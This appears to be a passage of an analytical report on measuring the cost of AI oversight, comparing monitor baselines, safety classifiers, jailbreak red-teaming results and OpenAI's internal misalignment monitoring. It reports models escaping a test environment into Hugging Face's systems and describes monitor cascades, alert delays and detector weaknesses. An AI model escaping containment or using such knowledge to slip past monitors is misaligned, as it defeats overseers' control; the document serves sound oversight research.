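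An auditor can avoid building an altered model by allocating the original's sampling budget more efficiently. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift the budget towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. This needs no training, but it requires a way to recognize such answers.

Outside auditors often can't see inside the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behavior from only prompts and responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an extreme one, the extreme answer has a probability of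 one in 1,000. This requires a severity score with intermediate levels, which is easy to define for the length of an answer but harder for a sudden act such as deleting a database. The method also uses artificial prompts, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often users will see the failure.

Failures may also cluster in a few inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems. On one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned where failures cluster and tested there more often, which gave equally precise estimates with up to 156 times fewer runs. The reduction was much smaller for some models and problems, including one case where it was 4 to 16 times. Safety failures may not cluster as neatly, and an auditor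 may not be able to describe the possible inputs as a list of blanks to fill in.

Human auditors often follow their suspicions and stop when they have seen enough, which invalidates ordinary statistics. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that stay valid when auditors do this, and that sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 observations. The tests check whether the model performs badly on some sizeable group of cases, not whether it fails once in 10,000 runs. By the exact version of the 3/p rule, 20 clean random runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Passing such an audit shows that the model performs well on all groups only if the auditor's strategy would have found a weak group if one existed.

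Kaur suggests checking the strength of an auditor's strategy by first trying it on a model known to have the problem. In one illustrative example, a team's testing campaign finds the problem 90% of the time in a dangerous model and raises a false alarm 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If the dangerous model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one half as often, a campaign that finds nothing is as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test set. The whole campaign counts as one run, however many prompts the team tries. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models that could be used for this check, but almost none publish how often their testers find the problem in them.

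## Choosing the baseline

Comparing the costs of two monitors is simple once they protect equally well, but choosing which monitor to compare with is harder. The new monitor in the hypothetical chatbot service is 25 times cheaper than the old one, perhaps only because the old one was wasteful.

### Five baselines

In that service, the old monitor used 25 units of computation per request and caught 95 of every 100 harmful requests. The new one uses 1 unit, which is 1% of the protected model's computation, and catches 80. Suppose also that the best published monitor uses 2 units and catches 90, and that a very small model uses 0.25 units and catches 76, just above the company's target of 75. All four have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

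| Baseline | Question it answers | Answer for the new monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | What does monitoring add to the bill? | 1% more computation |
| Current practice | What changes if the company switches? | 25 times cheaper, 15 fewer catches |
| Strongest known method | Is the monitor an advance on what others have built? | Half the cost, 10 fewer catches |
| Cheapest adequate method | Is the company paying more than it needs to? | Four times as expensive, 4 more catches |
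| A trivial rule, such as random alarms | Can the monitor tell harmful requests from harmless ones? | 80 catches, against 0.1 for flagging the same share at random |

A monitor's cost can be correctly measured against any of five baselines. Comparing it with no oversight gives the monitor's share of the alignment tax. A finance department would want the comparison with current practice. A researcher would care more about the strongest known method, and an operator with a fixed safety target would care more about the cheapest method that meets it. Comparing the monitor with a trivial rule tests whether it does anything useful.

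### The argument for a strong baseline

A saving is relative to some alternative, almost by definition. The next premise, that the relevant alternative is whatever a competent operator would do without the new method, is easier to dispute. The company in the example really will save 24 units per request when it switches, whether or not its old monitor was a sensible choice. But it could have saved 23 of those units by adopting the best published monitor, which also catches more. Those 23 units come from correcting an old mistake, so the inventors of the new monitor can take credit for only the remaining unit.

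Finally, a competent operator would give the alternative a suitable prompt, threshold and batch size. If all this is right, anyone who claims a saving should tune that alternative and then include it in the comparison.

### Weak baselines in other fields

Researchers have tested how much the choice of baseline matters in several fields where speed claims are common. In *Scalability! But at what COST?*, McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015) looked at software that spreads work over many processor cores. Its developers usually showed that it got faster as they added cores. McSherry and colleagues asked how many cores it needed to beat a simple program that does one thing at a time on one core. They compared published times with those of their own programs on a 2014 laptop. The tasks were to rank the accounts in a Twitter graph with about 1.5 billion connections and to find which accounts were connected.

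| | Cores | Ranking, seconds | Connections, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,784 |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 251 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 242 |
| One thread, simplest program | 1 | 300 | 153 |
| One thread, better program | 1 | 110 | 15 |

The better ranking program needs another 179 seconds to rearrange the data first. Even so, one core on a laptop was competitive with 128 cores in a cluster on ranking and about 16 times as fast on connections. Much of the large systems' work was overhead that they had created themselves, and spreading it over more cores made the systems look good. McSherry and colleagues admit that their comparisons aren't always fair, because a large system may handle problems that don't fit on a laptop or keep running when a machine fails.

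*Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) checked 50 papers on defences for computer systems against a list of 22 benchmarking flaws. Only one paper had none. Twelve used an unsuitable baseline, and five more didn't give enough detail to tell. Of the 15 papers where fair treatment of competitors was relevant, four treated them unfairly and two were unclear. Six of the 19 papers that should have tested for false alarms or missed attacks didn't.

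It is easy to understate an AI monitor's overhead by choosing a baseline that already includes part of it. Suppose a service takes 10 seconds to answer, 10.4 seconds with software that captures the model's activations, and 10.5 seconds when a probe also reads them. The probe's overhead is about 1% relative to the service with the capture software running, but 5% relative to the original service.

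The largest of these surveys of speed claims is *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024). It covers 76 articles claiming that machine learning solved the equations that describe fluids faster or with less computation than standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline. They considered a comparison fair only if it used an efficient standard method and compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Without the requirement of equal accuracy or running time, a researcher could run the same solver at high and low precision and report the low-precision run as a large speedup.

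McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method won. One method went from 24 times faster than the baseline to 10 times slower. Another stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers, not a random sample, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

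Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, separated the causes of one such inflated figure. Topology optimization decides where to put material in a structure, for example to make it as stiff as possible. Judging by published timings, a machine-learning method called OAT was 134 times as fast as a classical program. When Yang and Wang ran both on one machine, the ratio was 78.6. Using an efficient version of the same classical algorithm reduced it to 18.6, and stopping that version as soon as its design was as stiff as OAT's reduced it to 3.47. Each of these two changes cut the ratio four- or fivefold. Yang and Wang chose the stopping point after the runs, which favours the classical program.

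Judging other people's baselines is partly subjective. Yang and Wang reviewed 28 speed claims and found 11 without evidence of equal quality, while the language models they used to check the same claims found eight.

### Objections to a demanding baseline

Competent operators may do different things because their situations differ. For example, a company that rents a model over the internet can't read its activations, so it can't use a probe. This is a good reason to report more than one baseline and say whom each is for. McSherry and colleagues did this with two single-threaded programs, one for systems with little memory and one for systems with plenty.

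Strong competing methods may also be secret. Researchers can't run a monitor that a company keeps to itself and shouldn't be expected to beat it, but they can claim an advance over the best public method. Yang and Wang applied a similar rule by date, using only components that were public before the methods they were testing. Companies can use their own secret monitors as baselines, but outsiders can't check how good those baselines were. Anthropic's claim of a 40-fold saving, for instance, is relative to its own classifier.

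Tuning takes work, and researchers have little incentive to do it for a competing method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training AI by trial and error, recommends giving the baseline at least as much care and computation as the new method, and stating the budget. That seems a reasonable minimum. But if the competing method works well only after a month of tuning, that month is part of its fixed cost. A small operator might sensibly use the default settings, and the untuned method is then the right baseline for that operator.

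The last objection is that new methods deserve time. A prototype may lose to an established method that engineers have refined for years and still turn out to be the better idea. McGreivy and Hakim agree that losing to a baseline shouldn't be enough to get an article rejected. This supports publishing the loss and explaining why the new method might improve, but it doesn't justify calling the method cheaper before it is, especially since the established one may improve too.

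### RESCUE: is an alarm worth acting on?

No oversight is the simplest of the five baselines, but it can be hard to beat. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with monitors that watch AI-controlled robot arms in simulation and raise an alarm when a task seems to be failing. The researchers ran 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed, and saved the state of the simulation at regular intervals. They then went back to saved moments and tried something else 128,340 times.

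How much an alarm can help depends on what happens after it. In one setting, 66 attempts failed, and only 14 of them had a saved moment from which carrying on gave a good enough chance of success. Adding the option of a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go and backs away, raised that number to 34.

A simpler response is to stop and start again. Each reset costs 1 by definition, and the time that a typical successful attempt takes costs 0.1. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, but it doesn't save a reset, because the robot needs one after a failure anyway. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded wastes a reset and requires a new attempt. The two effects cancel out at this rate:

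break-even false-alarm rate = (failures ÷ successes) × share of failures caught × saving per catch ÷ cost per false alarm

One of the monitors counts how long it has been since the arm last made a substantial movement. In the setting with 66 failures, the calculation for this monitor goes as follows:

1. The robot fails 13.7% of the time, so there are 0.159 failures for every success.
2. The monitor catches 87.9% of the failures.
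3. It raises the alarm at step 133 on average, and failed attempts otherwise run to step 220. Each catch saves 87 steps, which cost about 0.09.
4. A false alarm costs 1 for the reset and 0.297 for completing the task afresh, minus 0.056 for the steps that the robot no longer takes. The total is about 1.24.

The break-even false-alarm rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 ÷ 1.24, or about 1%. It is this low because a false alarm costs nearly 14 times what a catch saves, and there are about six successes, each a chance for a false alarm, for every failure. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so by this model, using it raised the cost of a completed task by 28%, from 0.297 to 0.381. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would break even at only about 3%, below the 5% that the monitors were set to target.

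They then compared the usual ways of approving a monitor with the effect of acting on its alarms, across 15 combinations of a real monitor and a robot setting. Five measures of detection and timing gave 75 verdicts, and each cost comparison gave 15. A monitor passed only if its result was better than the reference by more than the statistical uncertainty.

| Test | Passed |
|---|---|
| Detection and timing measures | 61 of 75 |
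| Lower cost than random alarms at the same rate | 5 of 15 |
| Lower cost than never intervening | 0 of 15 |

The 75 verdicts overlap a good deal, so they aren't 75 independent successes. The zero shows only that no monitor was clearly better than leaving the robot alone, not that every monitor was harmful. When the researchers weakened the robots to make them fail more often, one kind of monitor had a lower cost in three of six evaluations than never intervening. But none of those settings passed the stricter test in the table, which allows for similarities between tasks.

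Random alarms were a poor baseline because they cause so many pointless resets that a monitor can beat them and still make things worse. When the researchers reversed the movement monitor's score so that it raised alarms on the wrong attempts, it still had a lower cost than random alarms in all four settings.

Stopping every attempt at step 168 was a better trivial rule than the movement monitor. It cost 0.004 more per task than never intervening, while the monitor cost 0.084 more. Differences in attempt length also made detection look easier than it was. All the failures were attempts that ran out of time, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers limited the movement monitor to the early part of each attempt, its AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

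In the main settings, two obvious improvements still left no monitor clearly better than doing nothing. The first, using the scripted recovery instead of a reset, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. The second was choosing thresholds to minimize cost, and in five of eight cases the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new attempts.

These results come from simulated robots with assumed costs. The conclusion about the movement monitor held when the researchers halved the assumed cost of time or multiplied it by five, but failures in the simulation never cause damage, as they might on a real robot. If stopping a failure early also prevented damage worth 0.6 resets, the formula would put the movement monitor at about break-even. For a monitor for weapons requests, the harm from a missed case would far outweigh the other costs, and never intervening would be a much weaker baseline.

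The result seems to extend to language-model agents whose failures are ordinary mistakes. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that interrupting agents to correct them hurt performance when the agents usually succeeded. When they usually failed, it raised their success rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points, even with an ideal critic. The paper recommends running a small pilot before deployment to measure how often interruptions rescue a task and how often they ruin one.

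### Word counts against language models

A classifier that counts words is a useful simple baseline for a monitor that reads text. The standard version, TF-IDF, gives each word a score that rises with how often the word appears in the text and falls with how common it is in other texts. A simple formula then combines the scores. Classifying a page of text this way takes perhaps a few thousand operations, while a language model with 4 billion parameters needs trillions.

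Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared word-count classifiers and probes with GPT-5.2 on nine tasks that involve reading a model's chain of thought or conversation. One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Another was to predict whether Gemma 3 27B, after being told repeatedly that its answers were wrong, would use a command to delete itself. The best word-count classifier or probe beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor on six of the nine tasks. On the stopping task, GPT-5.2 answered yes almost every time, although yes was correct only half the time.

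This is weaker evidence against language-model monitors than it looks. The researchers were looking for tasks on which GPT-5.2 did badly, which partly explains its poor results. The simple methods also learned from labelled examples of each task, and the probes had 50 rounds of automatic tuning. GPT-5.2 saw at most a handful of examples, and the researchers say they probably didn't find the best prompt, so in some ways the language model was the weak baseline. Still, the results show that an operator with labelled data should try word counts before paying for GPT-5.2.

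Word counts can also nearly match probes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studies flattering or overly agreeable answers, word counts came within 0.01 to 0.08 of the probes' AUC. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Both kinds of text contain distinctive words. Word counts did clearly worse than a method that reads activations when judging whether a text's tone is positive or negative.

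Vocabulary alone isn't enough for some tasks. McKenzie and colleagues tried several word-count classifiers for spotting high-stakes conversations, and even the best did significantly worse than their attention probe. This makes the probe's compute savings over a language model more convincing, because the obvious lower-compute alternative wasn't good enough.

A detector that scores well on one test set can also score poorly on another. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors, including a TF-IDF classifier, to recognize agents that were following an attacker's instructions. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it on the AgentDojo benchmark. When they trained the detectors on a different benchmark, none did better than chance on AgentDojo. A language-model monitor with no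 training on either benchmark scored 0.930, so an operator who expects new kinds of attack may have good reason to pay for one. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, that monitor would still raise about nine false alarms for every real attack when using an open model and its standard decision rule.

### REALGUARD and CoLaGuard: 13 times faster than what?

Two recent safety classifiers show how a reported speed-up depends on the baseline. Both are meant to replace GuardReasoner, which writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before it decides whether a request or answer is harmful. The new classifiers reason in activations instead, feeding them back into the model a few times before writing a short verdict.

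*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a classifier that is 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast as GuardReasoner, depending on the classifier's size. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports a 12.9-fold speed-up for CoLaGuard. An operator who uses GuardReasoner would save time by switching to either classifier, with no loss of average accuracy.

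But many safety classifiers write no reasoning. They are often called single-pass classifiers, though most write a few tokens for the verdict. Liu and colleagues tested several of them. The F1 score in this table combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, and is averaged over three tasks: finding harmful requests, finding harmful answers and recognizing refusals.

| Classifier | Written reasoning | F1 score | Milliseconds per input |
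|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | Yes | 83.95 | 792 |
| REALGUARD 8B | No | 84.91 | 57 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 84.50 | 64 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | No | 84.52 | 54 |
| WildGuard | No | 81.68 | 74 |

REALGUARD is 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner, but about 5% slower than the 4B version of Qwen3Guard, which it beats by 0.4 points of F1. The paper reports the Qwen3Guard comparison in a table, but its abstract gives only the speed-up over GuardReasoner.

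Tuning Qwen3Guard could remove REALGUARD's remaining advantage. Qwen3Guard labels some texts "controversial", and the operator decides whether to treat those as harmful. The scores above were calculated with them counted as harmless. That works better for requests, but counting them as harmful works better for answers. An operator who used the better setting for each would get an average of 85.3 from the 4B version, slightly above REALGUARD, with no extra computation. I picked those settings from the test results, which favours Qwen3Guard, so a fair test would choose them on separate data.

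The most informative comparison uses the same model. Liu and colleagues also trained the 8B model to give verdicts directly, with no reasoning of any kind. It scored 2.1 points lower than REALGUARD, which suggests that reasoning in activations improves accuracy. It took 68 milliseconds, 19% longer than REALGUARD, even though it needs slightly fewer passes through the model. Something other than the method probably caused the difference in speed, so it would be safer to describe REALGUARD as more accurate than a direct classifier and about as fast.

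CoLaGuard's developers include a single-pass classifier, Llama Guard 3, in their timings. CoLaGuard takes about three times as long (342 milliseconds against 111) and scores 8.2 points higher. The extra time is reasonable for that gain, but Llama Guard 3 is a weak baseline for accuracy. WildGuard, which Sai and colleagues scored but didn't time, comes within 1.3 points of CoLaGuard. CoLaGuard still compares well, because it is somewhat faster than WildGuard in Liu and colleagues' timings. Qwen3Guard is a stronger baseline, but CoLaGuard's developers left it out of their results. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 4B version is slightly faster than CoLaGuard and 4.3 points better on requests, and it is 0.6 points worse on answers with the stricter setting.

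### Business as usual: the cost of the EU AI Act

The same problem arises when governments estimate what oversight will cost a whole economy. After the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank, used the Commission's supporting research to estimate that complying would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years.

The supporting research came from CEPS, another think tank. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected to this use of its figures. Its estimate that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system was for a company that didn't already meet any of the requirements. Most companies already do some of the work. They test whether their products are accurate, for example, because customers wouldn't buy them otherwise. If a company spends €1 million on a system and already does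 60% of the required work, the law adds €68,000 rather than €170,000.

CEPS also pointed out that the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were 10% of the total. It suspected that the larger estimate came from applying the 17% to all AI investment. If so, correcting this would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion, before any allowance for business as usual. Ben Mueller, who wrote the report with the larger estimate, replied in Tech Monitor that the law's vague definitions and regulators' power to extend the list would probably increase the share of systems it covered.

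The two sides also disagreed about quality-management systems, which are formal procedures for checking a company's work. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller counted this cost, but Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

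Neither counting the full set-up cost nor leaving it out suits every company. A medical-device manufacturer with an established system would pay little extra, while a start-up without one could pay the full amount. An estimate for the whole economy should therefore multiply the cost by the share of affected companies that lack a system. If that share were 20%, the average set-up cost would be about €39,000 to €66,000 per affected company. Counting the full cost for all of them would then make the estimate five times too high, and leaving it out would omit a cost that could be serious for the smallest firms.

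## How papers and developers report the cost of oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published overhead figures for monitoring real work. Anthropic's newest classifiers add about 1%, and OpenAI's monitoring of its internal research adds about 20%. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude writes their training examples to follow a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. In the 2025 version, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer.

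Anthropic reported that this version used 23.7% more computation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but the increase was not statistically significant.

This claim is clear because it includes the unit, the protected model, the baseline (no classifiers) and the effect on quality. But it would be a mistake to combine it with the best-known test of the classifiers, because that test used an earlier prototype that needed too much computation and refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In that test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one method that worked on all ten forbidden questions.

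For their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system in three steps:

1. **Exchange classifier.** A single classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, reads the answer together with the request. It costs 50% more than the previous generation, which used a smaller model to read the answers.
2. **Cascade.** A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a second one, built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and about three times as large.
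3. **Final system.** A probe on the protected model's activations replaces the small classifier and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic. The final score for those cases combines the probe's score with the second classifier's.

The paper sets the cost of the previous generation at 100. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals per million requests |
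|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 500 |

The paper's "relative compute overhead (%)" column sets the previous generation of classifiers to 100 as a reference point, so a hurried reader could think those classifiers doubled the compute needed to run Claude. The announcement's "50% increase in compute" for the exchange classifier can be misread the same way, because it is also relative to the previous classifiers. If those added 23.7% to the protected model's computation, the exchange classifier would add about 36%.

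### Where the 40-fold saving comes from

The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of any system in the paper. The reduction is smaller against other baselines.

| Baseline | Relative cost | Saving from the final system |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 43-fold |
| Previous generation | 100 | 29-fold |
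| The newer classifier, reading all traffic | about 64 | 18-fold |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 8-fold |

The paper doesn't state the figure of 64, but its other figures imply it. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, which leaves 6.4 units for the second classifier to read a tenth of the traffic, so reading all of it would take about 64 units. The final system sends 5.5% of the traffic to the same kind of classifier, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, which matches the published cost.

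The 43-fold saving is thus the product of two smaller ones. Replacing the old exchange classifier with a newer model and better software saves a factor of about 2.3, and having a probe choose which 5.5% of the traffic the new classifier reads saves a factor of 18. The factor of 18 is the fairest measure of the design, because a competent operator would have adopted the newer classifier anyway.

The cascade's 5.4-fold saving comes from the same two sources. Cunningham and colleagues say that the updated second-stage classifier alone brought a threefold reduction, and they stress the importance of software improvements. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the two-stage design. The calculation above suggests a more even split, with a factor of about 2.3 from each. Either way, much of the saving would have been available without a cascade.

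The paper also reports that, on a fixed set of test conversations, a similar probe and classifier achieved a hundredfold saving over running the classifier on every exchange. A saving that large requires the probe to pass only about 1% of exchanges to the classifier. The production probe passed on 5.5%, so its saving was 18-fold.

### The announced 1%

Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the new system would add roughly 1% to computation "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Multiplying the old system's 23.7% by the new system's relative compute of 3.5% gives a similar figure, 0.8%, but the match may be a coincidence because the 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

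The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in a month of "shadow deployment", in which the classifiers scored real traffic without affecting users. Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models, so the same classifiers would probably add more than 1% to Sonnet's computation. If Sonnet 4.5 needs a third as much computation per token as Opus 4.0, the overhead would be about 3%. That would still be small, but outsiders don't have both the overhead and the refusal rate for the same model.

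The baseline for refusals also changes. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. In the paper's own table, the previous generation's rate is 0.073%, and from that baseline the drop would be about 32%. In a service with a million requests a day, switching from the cascade to the final system would cut the classifiers' computation to an eighth and add 140 refusals a day. That is probably a good trade, but the abstract's claim of "dramatically reduced" refusal rates depends on the 2025 baseline.

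It is harder to tell whether the systems protect equally well, because testers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in 198,000 on the final system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7 in the final system, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test conditions between rounds, modifying the rewards and the questions. The results give no sign that the final system is weaker, and it may well be stronger, but one vulnerability is too few to establish a rate.

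Testing the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours, nearly a person-year of work. This is a fixed cost, so the 1% doesn't include it. At $30 an hour it would come to about $52,000.

Developers can also offer prizes for such work instead of paying by the hour. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to four of the participants, an average of about $15 for each hour the whole group spent. A company's accounts include the prizes but not the hours people worked without pay.

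### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's figure comes from a different kind of oversight. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, internal tests suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI responded by monitoring much more of its own research.

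OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. According to the post, the overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation work.

The monitoring is a cascade in which each stage uses more computation than the last. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

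OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the two periods follow one another, a run could continue for an hour after the system first flagged the activity. Like other late checks, this one may come too late to stop an individual harmful action.

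The requirement covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. For Astra, it also covers all other inference with tools. The company previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Wider coverage can multiply the total cost while the overhead stays at 20%, because the monitored computation grows along with the monitoring.

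OpenAI has not said publicly how much computation its monitoring uses in total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its computation it monitors. If that share is 10%, monitoring adds 2% to OpenAI's total computation, and if it is 50%, monitoring adds 10%. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson told The Register that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

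Even within a monitored training run, the 20% figure overstates the increase in total computation. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts, which is inference, and updating the model's weights. If generating attempts takes 70% of a run's computation, increasing that part by 20% adds 14% to the run's total.

The 20% also leaves out delay, which is a time-to-deployment tax in Leike's terms. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

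However, the whole pause shouldn't be counted as a cost of oversight. The company used the time to expand its monitoring, but it also hardened its research environments, and that is containment rather than oversight. The pause may also have used up less than two weeks of chip time, since chips that aren't training one model can do other work. By late October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the resumption of frontier training with stronger defences.

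OpenAI had promised more detail about the monitoring, and it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on 29 October 2026. It describes four automated layers that run before people respond: activation probes, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an agent that investigates further, and a final automated investigation.

### Why the two percentages can't be ranked

A large percentage overhead on a small workload can add as much compute as a small percentage overhead on a large one. Suppose a company uses 20,000 GPU-hours a day to serve customers and 1,000 for internal tests. Classifiers that add 1% to the customer workload and monitoring that adds 20% to the internal tests would each use 200 GPU-hours a day.

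The two systems also do different jobs. Anthropic's classifiers detect one family of dangerous topics in conversations, and must do so while the customer waits. OpenAI's system detects many kinds of misbehaviour in long sequences of actions, where each step may look harmless on its own. It makes sense to use more computation for the second job.

Both systems are cascades that start with a probe, so their overhead is roughly the share of work that reaches the later stages multiplied by the computation needed to examine it. In Anthropic's system, 5.5% of traffic reaches a classifier, so an overhead of 1% would mean that the classifier uses about 18% as much computation as the protected model does on the same exchange. This is a rough estimate because the 5.5% and 1% figures come from different models' traffic.

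OpenAI's August post gives neither the share of sessions investigated nor the computation each investigation takes. If investigating a session takes twice as much computation as the session itself, a 20% overhead means investigators examine about one session in ten. OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills, so its internal work probably contains far more suspicious-looking activity than customers' chats. The same monitoring system could therefore have a much lower overhead on ordinary traffic.

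Neither figure covers all of its company's oversight. The 1% is for one set of classifiers, and Anthropic also reviews its internal agents' activity after the fact. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about such reviews.

Finally, the August post doesn't give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate alongside the 20%.

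### The published figures side by side

This table compares the Anthropic and OpenAI figures with several from earlier sections, including those from Anthropic's study of cheap monitors, the BELLS-O price comparison and OpenAI's study of the monitorability tax. "Divided by" gives each figure's denominator.

| Source | Reported cost | Unit | Divided by | Baseline | Equal quality? | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
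| Anthropic, 2025 classifiers | 23.7% more | Computation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use | No classifiers | Far fewer jailbreaks, slightly more refusals | Building and testing |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 classifiers | 40 times less | Computation | Another monitor's use | Exchange classifier | No sign of weaker protection, more refusals | Training, 1,736 hours of testing |
| Anthropic, 2026 announcement | About 1% more | Computation | Claude Opus 4.0's use | No classifiers | Refusals measured on a different model | Training, 1,736 hours of testing |
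| OpenAI, internal monitoring | About 20% more | Computation | The inference it monitors | No monitoring | Not stated | Staff time, the training pause |
| Anthropic, cheap monitors | One extra layer instead of about 25% more | Computation | Protected model's use | Separate classifier | About equal on a fixed test set | Training |
| McKenzie and colleagues | About a million times less | FLOPs | Another monitor's use | 8B language model | Similar AUC, fewer catches at 1% false alarms | Producing the activations, training |
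| *The Agent Knew* | 4 to 64 times as much | FLOPs | The agent's turn | No monitor | Slightly more accurate than a probe | People's time |
| REALGUARD | 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast | Seconds | Another monitor's time | GuardReasoner | About equal | Training |
| BELLS-O | $0.49 for GPT-5.2 | Money | 1,000 prompts | Other monitors | No, but both error rates given | Setting up, wrong refusals |
| READY | 39% of cases for GPT-5.4 | Human reviews | All cases | 30% for Claude Sonnet 5 | Same target, different results | Reviewers' hours |
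| Monitorability tax | Extra computation, no single figure | Computation | A larger model's use | The larger model | Equal capability, easier to monitor | Users' waiting time |

The largest reported savings come from comparing one monitor's cost with another's, which doesn't show how much oversight adds to the cost of running an AI system. None of the figures combines the cost of computation with the cost of people's time, which can be larger.

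AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its operators. Papers in this field often report the cost of oversight as the share of outputs sent for review and the usefulness lost.

### A short reporting form

Much of the missing information would fit on a half-page form. This one has example entries for the invented chatbot service, which receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful.

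| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What does the oversight cover, and what does it look for? | All requests, for help with weapons |
| What does it use, and in what unit? | 1 unit of computation per request, estimated from FLOPs |
| What is the reference cost? | 100 units for the protected model, so the overhead is 1% |
| What do the alternatives cost? | Best published monitor: 2 units. Cheapest that meets the target: 0.25 units |
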